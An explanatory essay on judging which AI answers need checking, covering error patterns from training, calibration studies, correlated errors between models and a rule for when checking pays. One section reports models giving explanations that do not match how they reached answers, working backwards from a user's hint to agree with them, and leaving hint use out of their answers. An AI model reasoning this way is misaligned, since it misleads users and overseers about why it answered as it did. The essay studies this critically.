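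Knowledge of the subject may matter more than knowledge of AI. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at accepting helpful recommendations and rejecting misleading ones, apparently because they could judge the code themselves. This is also a correlation, and these students may have differed in other ways. Students were partly aware of their over-reliance. The correlation between how much they thought they over-relied and how much they did was 0.36, so their estimates accounted for only about 13% of the variation.

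Changing how people use AI can help them rely on it appropriately, even if their beliefs about it stay the same. The same study cites earlier research in which people over-relied less if they had to think before accepting a recommendation. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources, so the doctors who had access to it probably rejected or never requested much useful advice. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI first assessed each case independently, and the AI then synthesized the two assessments. Doctors who worked this way scored 82 to 85%, and those using conventional resources scored 75%.

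## How can one tell which answers need checking?

Checking every answer would use up most of the time that an AI system saves, so people have to choose which ones to check. An overall score helps little, because a user who knows that an assistant gets 95% of its answers right still needs some idea of which ones are likely to be wrong. She can look for clues in how developers trained the model and in what the model writes about its own answers.

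### Predicting errors from the training task

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that people can predict a language model's errors from the task it was trained on. The paper compares this to explaining animals' abilities by how they live. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and finds them months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on stored seeds. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next word of internet text, so it should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the question.

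Their argument uses Bayes' rule. Looking for the most probable output given an input is equivalent to looking for the output with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor measures how well an output accounts for the input, and the second how common that output is as text. Only one output fits a coded message, so the second factor shouldn't matter. But a model estimates the first factor imperfectly, which leaves wrong outputs with some probability. Suppose the model estimates that the correct sentence fits the message 20 times as well as a familiar but wrong one, and the familiar sentence is 100 times as common. The wrong sentence is then five times as probable.

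McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages with this shift when the answer was a likely sentence, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" It decoded 13% when the answer was a jumble of words, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

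GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. A cipher with a shift of 12 follows the same rule as one with a shift of 13 but is over 100 times rarer on the internet. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It also correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

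Errors like the one about the apocalypse are hard to notice because the model has replaced an unlikely truth with something that reads more naturally. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to five models and found these effects again. They claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models can't do the harder ones.

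### What happened with later models

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was an early model trained specifically to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that it did much better than earlier models, especially on rare tasks. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also used more tokens on some rare tasks, including far more to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first, though it was almost as accurate (99.9% against 100%).

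Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, found the same weakness in GPT-4o, which they tested at the end of 2024. It encoded or decoded 82% of English messages correctly with a shift of 3, the classic Caesar cipher, and 34% with a shift of 9. With nonsense words, the figures were 16% and 18%. When asked to write out the full table of letter substitutions first, GPT-4o produced correct tables but got only 2% of English messages right with a shift of 9. A correct table therefore gave a user little reason to trust the message below it. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) reports that giving models a written strategy for the task helped most with the less common shifts.

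Models from 2026 make related mistakes on questions that look familiar but aren't. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 short questions, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street. Walking is the usual advice for short distances, but the car has to get there too. The models averaged 40% on questions of this type and 95% on questions about rapid growth, which resemble well-known puzzles. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3% overall, with perfect scores on five types of question and 40% on two others. Each type had only five questions, so these figures are rough, but someone who relied on the overall score would have misjudged the model's accuracy on both groups.

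But some errors can't be predicted from how common something is in training text. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* examined whether Qwen2.5 models multiplied more accurately when the numbers were common in web text. The correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.27 in the smallest model but only 0.04 in the largest, so frequency barely helped predict which products the largest model would get wrong. GPT-5.2 can write software to simulate the flow of fluids, but when asked whether 11000 contains an odd or even number of 1s, it answered "odd". A user who knew only that models do better on likely text would have had no reason to expect an error on that particular string.

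Knowing how developers trained a model is most useful for judging which questions it is more likely to get wrong. A user has reason to be more careful with a rare name, an unusual version of a familiar task, or a question whose obvious answer is wrong because of one detail. But she can't work out from the training how often the model will fail on any of these, and further training can remove a weakness that existed two years earlier.

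### What stated confidence is worth

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. To test whether its stated confidence is accurate, researchers collect answers given with the same confidence and count how many were right. Of the answers given at 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Ten answers are too few for this test, because even a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly eight right only 30% of the time, and six or fewer about 12% of the time. Researchers therefore use hundreds of answers, sort them into bands of confidence, and average the gaps between stated confidence and accuracy.

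Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If a model states 80% for each of ten answers and eight are right, it scores (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.16. If only five are right, it scores 0.34. A model that stated 100% for the eight right answers and 0% for the two wrong ones would score 0. So the Brier score also rewards a model for separating right answers from wrong ones, which is what someone needs when deciding what to check.

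ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models, was the worst at 0.367.

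Good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that look for evidence before answering. In one condition, GPT-5.6-sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90 to 100%. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right, so it made about eleven times as many errors as that confidence implied. All the models in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) were overconfident when judging whether future scientific advances were feasible, by 16 to 31 percentage points on average.

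The gap was larger still on unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that qualified for the main analysis, its average forecast was 61.7%, and it solved nine (10.3%). Of the eight problems it rated between 80 and 89%, it solved three. The forecasts were still useful for ranking, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician could sensibly use them to decide which problem to give the model first, but not to predict how many it would solve.

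Even ranking answers by a model's stated confidence can fail. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that on a task of judging authors' ages, the stated confidence of five of six leading models either carried no useful information about which answers were right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so a high figure mostly indicated which model had produced it. The paper cites Xie and colleagues, who argue that training on example texts tends to keep confidence calibrated, while training on rewards makes models overconfident.

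*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that this is to be expected, because a model's stated confidence is also generated text, and the model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right. That can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often when it stated higher confidence. A user can therefore treat low confidence as a reason to check an answer, but shouldn't skip checking just because the stated confidence is high.

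### Whether an explanation shows how the model got its answer

The reasons a model gives may have little to do with how it reached its answer, even though asking for them seems a better test than asking for a percentage. Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of adding 36 and 59 was one example, and Anthropic found others in the same research. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it representing the square root of 64 as an intermediate step, which matched its written reasoning. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, its written reasoning described a calculation, but they found no evidence that it had done one. If they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result.

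The missing calculation is the weaker finding, because the researchers' method captures only part of what the network does and could have overlooked it, whereas they observed the backward reasoning directly. The backward reasoning is also more worrying for users, who often reveal what answer they expect. Given a hard mathematics problem and an incorrect hint, Claude produced a plausible argument that agreed with the user.

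Later studies look for the same fault in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Researchers plant a hint in a question and, when a model follows it, check whether the model's output mentions it. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), an earlier study of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 found that their output acknowledged using some types of hint in as few as 25% of cases. The 2026 study covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 models. In 55.4% of them, only the thinking mentioned the hint, and in 11.8% neither the thinking nor the answer did. Someone who read only the answers would have learned about the hint in about a third of cases. The study identified mentions by keyword, so some of those answers may not have acknowledged that the hint was used.

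Models also give unfaithful reasons when no hint has been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model could answer "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The paper tests explanations by changing the prompt and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. Users can do the same. If an assistant recommends a train because it is cheaper than the coach, the user can ask again in a new conversation with the coach as the cheaper option. Repeating both versions a few times helps, since sampling alone may change the answer. If the assistant keeps recommending the train when the coach is cheaper, price was probably not the deciding reason.

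### A rule for deciding when to check

Even a likely error may not be worth looking for if it would do little harm. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss if someone acts on a wrong answer, *c* the cost of checking, and *d* the share of errors that the check catches. Checking is worthwhile on average when

d × p × L > c.

Suppose a wrong answer would cost $500, and a $5 check catches 80% of errors. If 2% of such answers are wrong, checking saves an average of 0.8 × 0.02 × $500 = $8 per answer, which is more than the check costs. If only 1% are wrong, it saves $4 and isn't worth the cost. Checking breaks even at an error rate of $5 / (0.8 × $500) = 1.25%.

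*p* has to be the error rate for the kind of question being asked. Suppose an assistant is wrong 1% of the time overall. Of every 1,000 questions, 900 are routine, with an error rate of 0.2%, and 100 are about obscure matters, with an error rate of 8.2%. Someone who used the overall rate would never check anything. But checking an answer about an obscure matter saves an average of $32.80, while checking a routine one saves 80 cents, so she should check all the obscure ones and none of the routine ones.

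People rarely know the error rate *p*, but they can work out the break-even point and ask whether *p* could plausibly be higher. By the rule of thumb for clean test records, showing that *p* is below 1.25% would take about 240 test questions of the same sort with no errors. Few users have such a record for the questions they care about. The formula also assumes that checks don't raise false alarms and that losing $500 is 100 times as bad as losing $5. Someone who couldn't afford to lose $500 should start checking at a lower error rate.

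### Why a second model is a weak check

The easiest check is often to ask another AI system. Suppose two models are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of questions. But if the second model is also wrong on 40% of the questions the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. The figures in the table are for the case where the models give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong.

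| | Independent errors | 40% of errors repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both models get wrong | 0.25% | 2% |
| Share of the first model's errors that the second exposes | 95% | 60% |
| Error rate when the models agree | 0.3% | 2.1% |

This can change which answers are worth checking. In the $500 example, an error rate of 0.3% would be well below the break-even point of 1.25%, so a user could accept any answer on which the models agreed. At 2.1%, the $5 check would still be worth paying for. Even then, asking the second model may be worthwhile if it costs only a few cents, particularly because a disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong.

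Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the models' error rates are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models are each wrong 5% of the time, the chance that both are wrong on the same question is 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the second model repeats 40% of the first's errors, the correlation is therefore about 0.37. Measured correlations are close to that. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found averages of 0.46 on a mixture of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one, among 15 models from nine families. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average of 0.39 among nine models used as judges, which together provided about as much information as 2.2 independent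 ones. All nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items.

Checking an answer with a model from a different company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues used probes on models' activations to judge whether statements were true, then compared pairs of models. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, but the share of false statements judged true for both models fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share was slightly higher across families than within them. Each model's accuracy mattered as much as how different the two models were.

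Two models that both get a question wrong also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one multiple-choice test, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of those legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

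Chen also gave 67 models a mathematics test and found that every model got the same 5.2% of the problems wrong. That is only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key could make even good models appear to fail together. Still, a check is most useful when it fails for different reasons from the model, as an official record, a calculation or an eyewitness usually does.

### Three requests to one assistant

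A woman and her brother are repairing a house they inherited, and she thinks he is avoiding his share of the cost. She asks an AI assistant to add up 14 receipts, name an article on how heirs usually divide such costs, and advise her on what to do about her brother. The assistant runs code to add up the receipts and names the article from memory.

If the code ran on the right figures, the total is very unlikely to contain an arithmetic error. She should check that it did run, because a model with access to a calculator may do a small sum without it, or make a mistake when using the result. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* points this out, and reports that GPT-5.2 without tools gave 10,314 for 127 × 82 when the correct answer is 10,414. She should also compare the figures in the code with her receipts, which takes a minute and would show whether the assistant had left one out or misread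 a 7 as a 1. Asking the assistant how confident it is would tell her almost nothing more.

The citation needs more care, because a model may replace unlikely text, such as the exact title of a little-read article, with something more familiar. The newest models reportedly almost never invent references, but a real article may still not support her point. ConfidenceBench included a related test of memory, with questions such as which word comes fifth in a certain chapter of a Harry Potter book. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on these questions, so an assistant's certainty about a title may be poor evidence that the title is correct. A library catalogue will show whether the article exists. If a false reference would waste $100 of her solicitor's time, and a search costs her $1 of her time and catches 95% of false references, she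 should search if the chance that the reference is false is above about 1%. She also has to read the article to find out whether it supports her point.

The advice is the hardest to check, because no record contains the right answer and there is no error rate to put into the formula. The assistant has heard only her side, and she has revealed what she hopes to hear, much as the user with the incorrect hint did. That experiment was about mathematics, though, and may not apply directly to personal advice. A second model would have the same one-sided account, so its agreement would show little about whether her brother is being unfair.

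She can check any factual claims in the advice separately, such as what the law requires of joint owners. She can also start a new conversation, describe the dispute as her brother might, and see whether the advice now favors him. If it does, the first answer probably favored her because of how she told the story. An angry letter could do lasting damage, so even a small chance that the advice is wrong is reason to check carefully before she sends one. She could begin by asking her brother what he has spent, since he may have paid cash for work that doesn't appear on her receipts.
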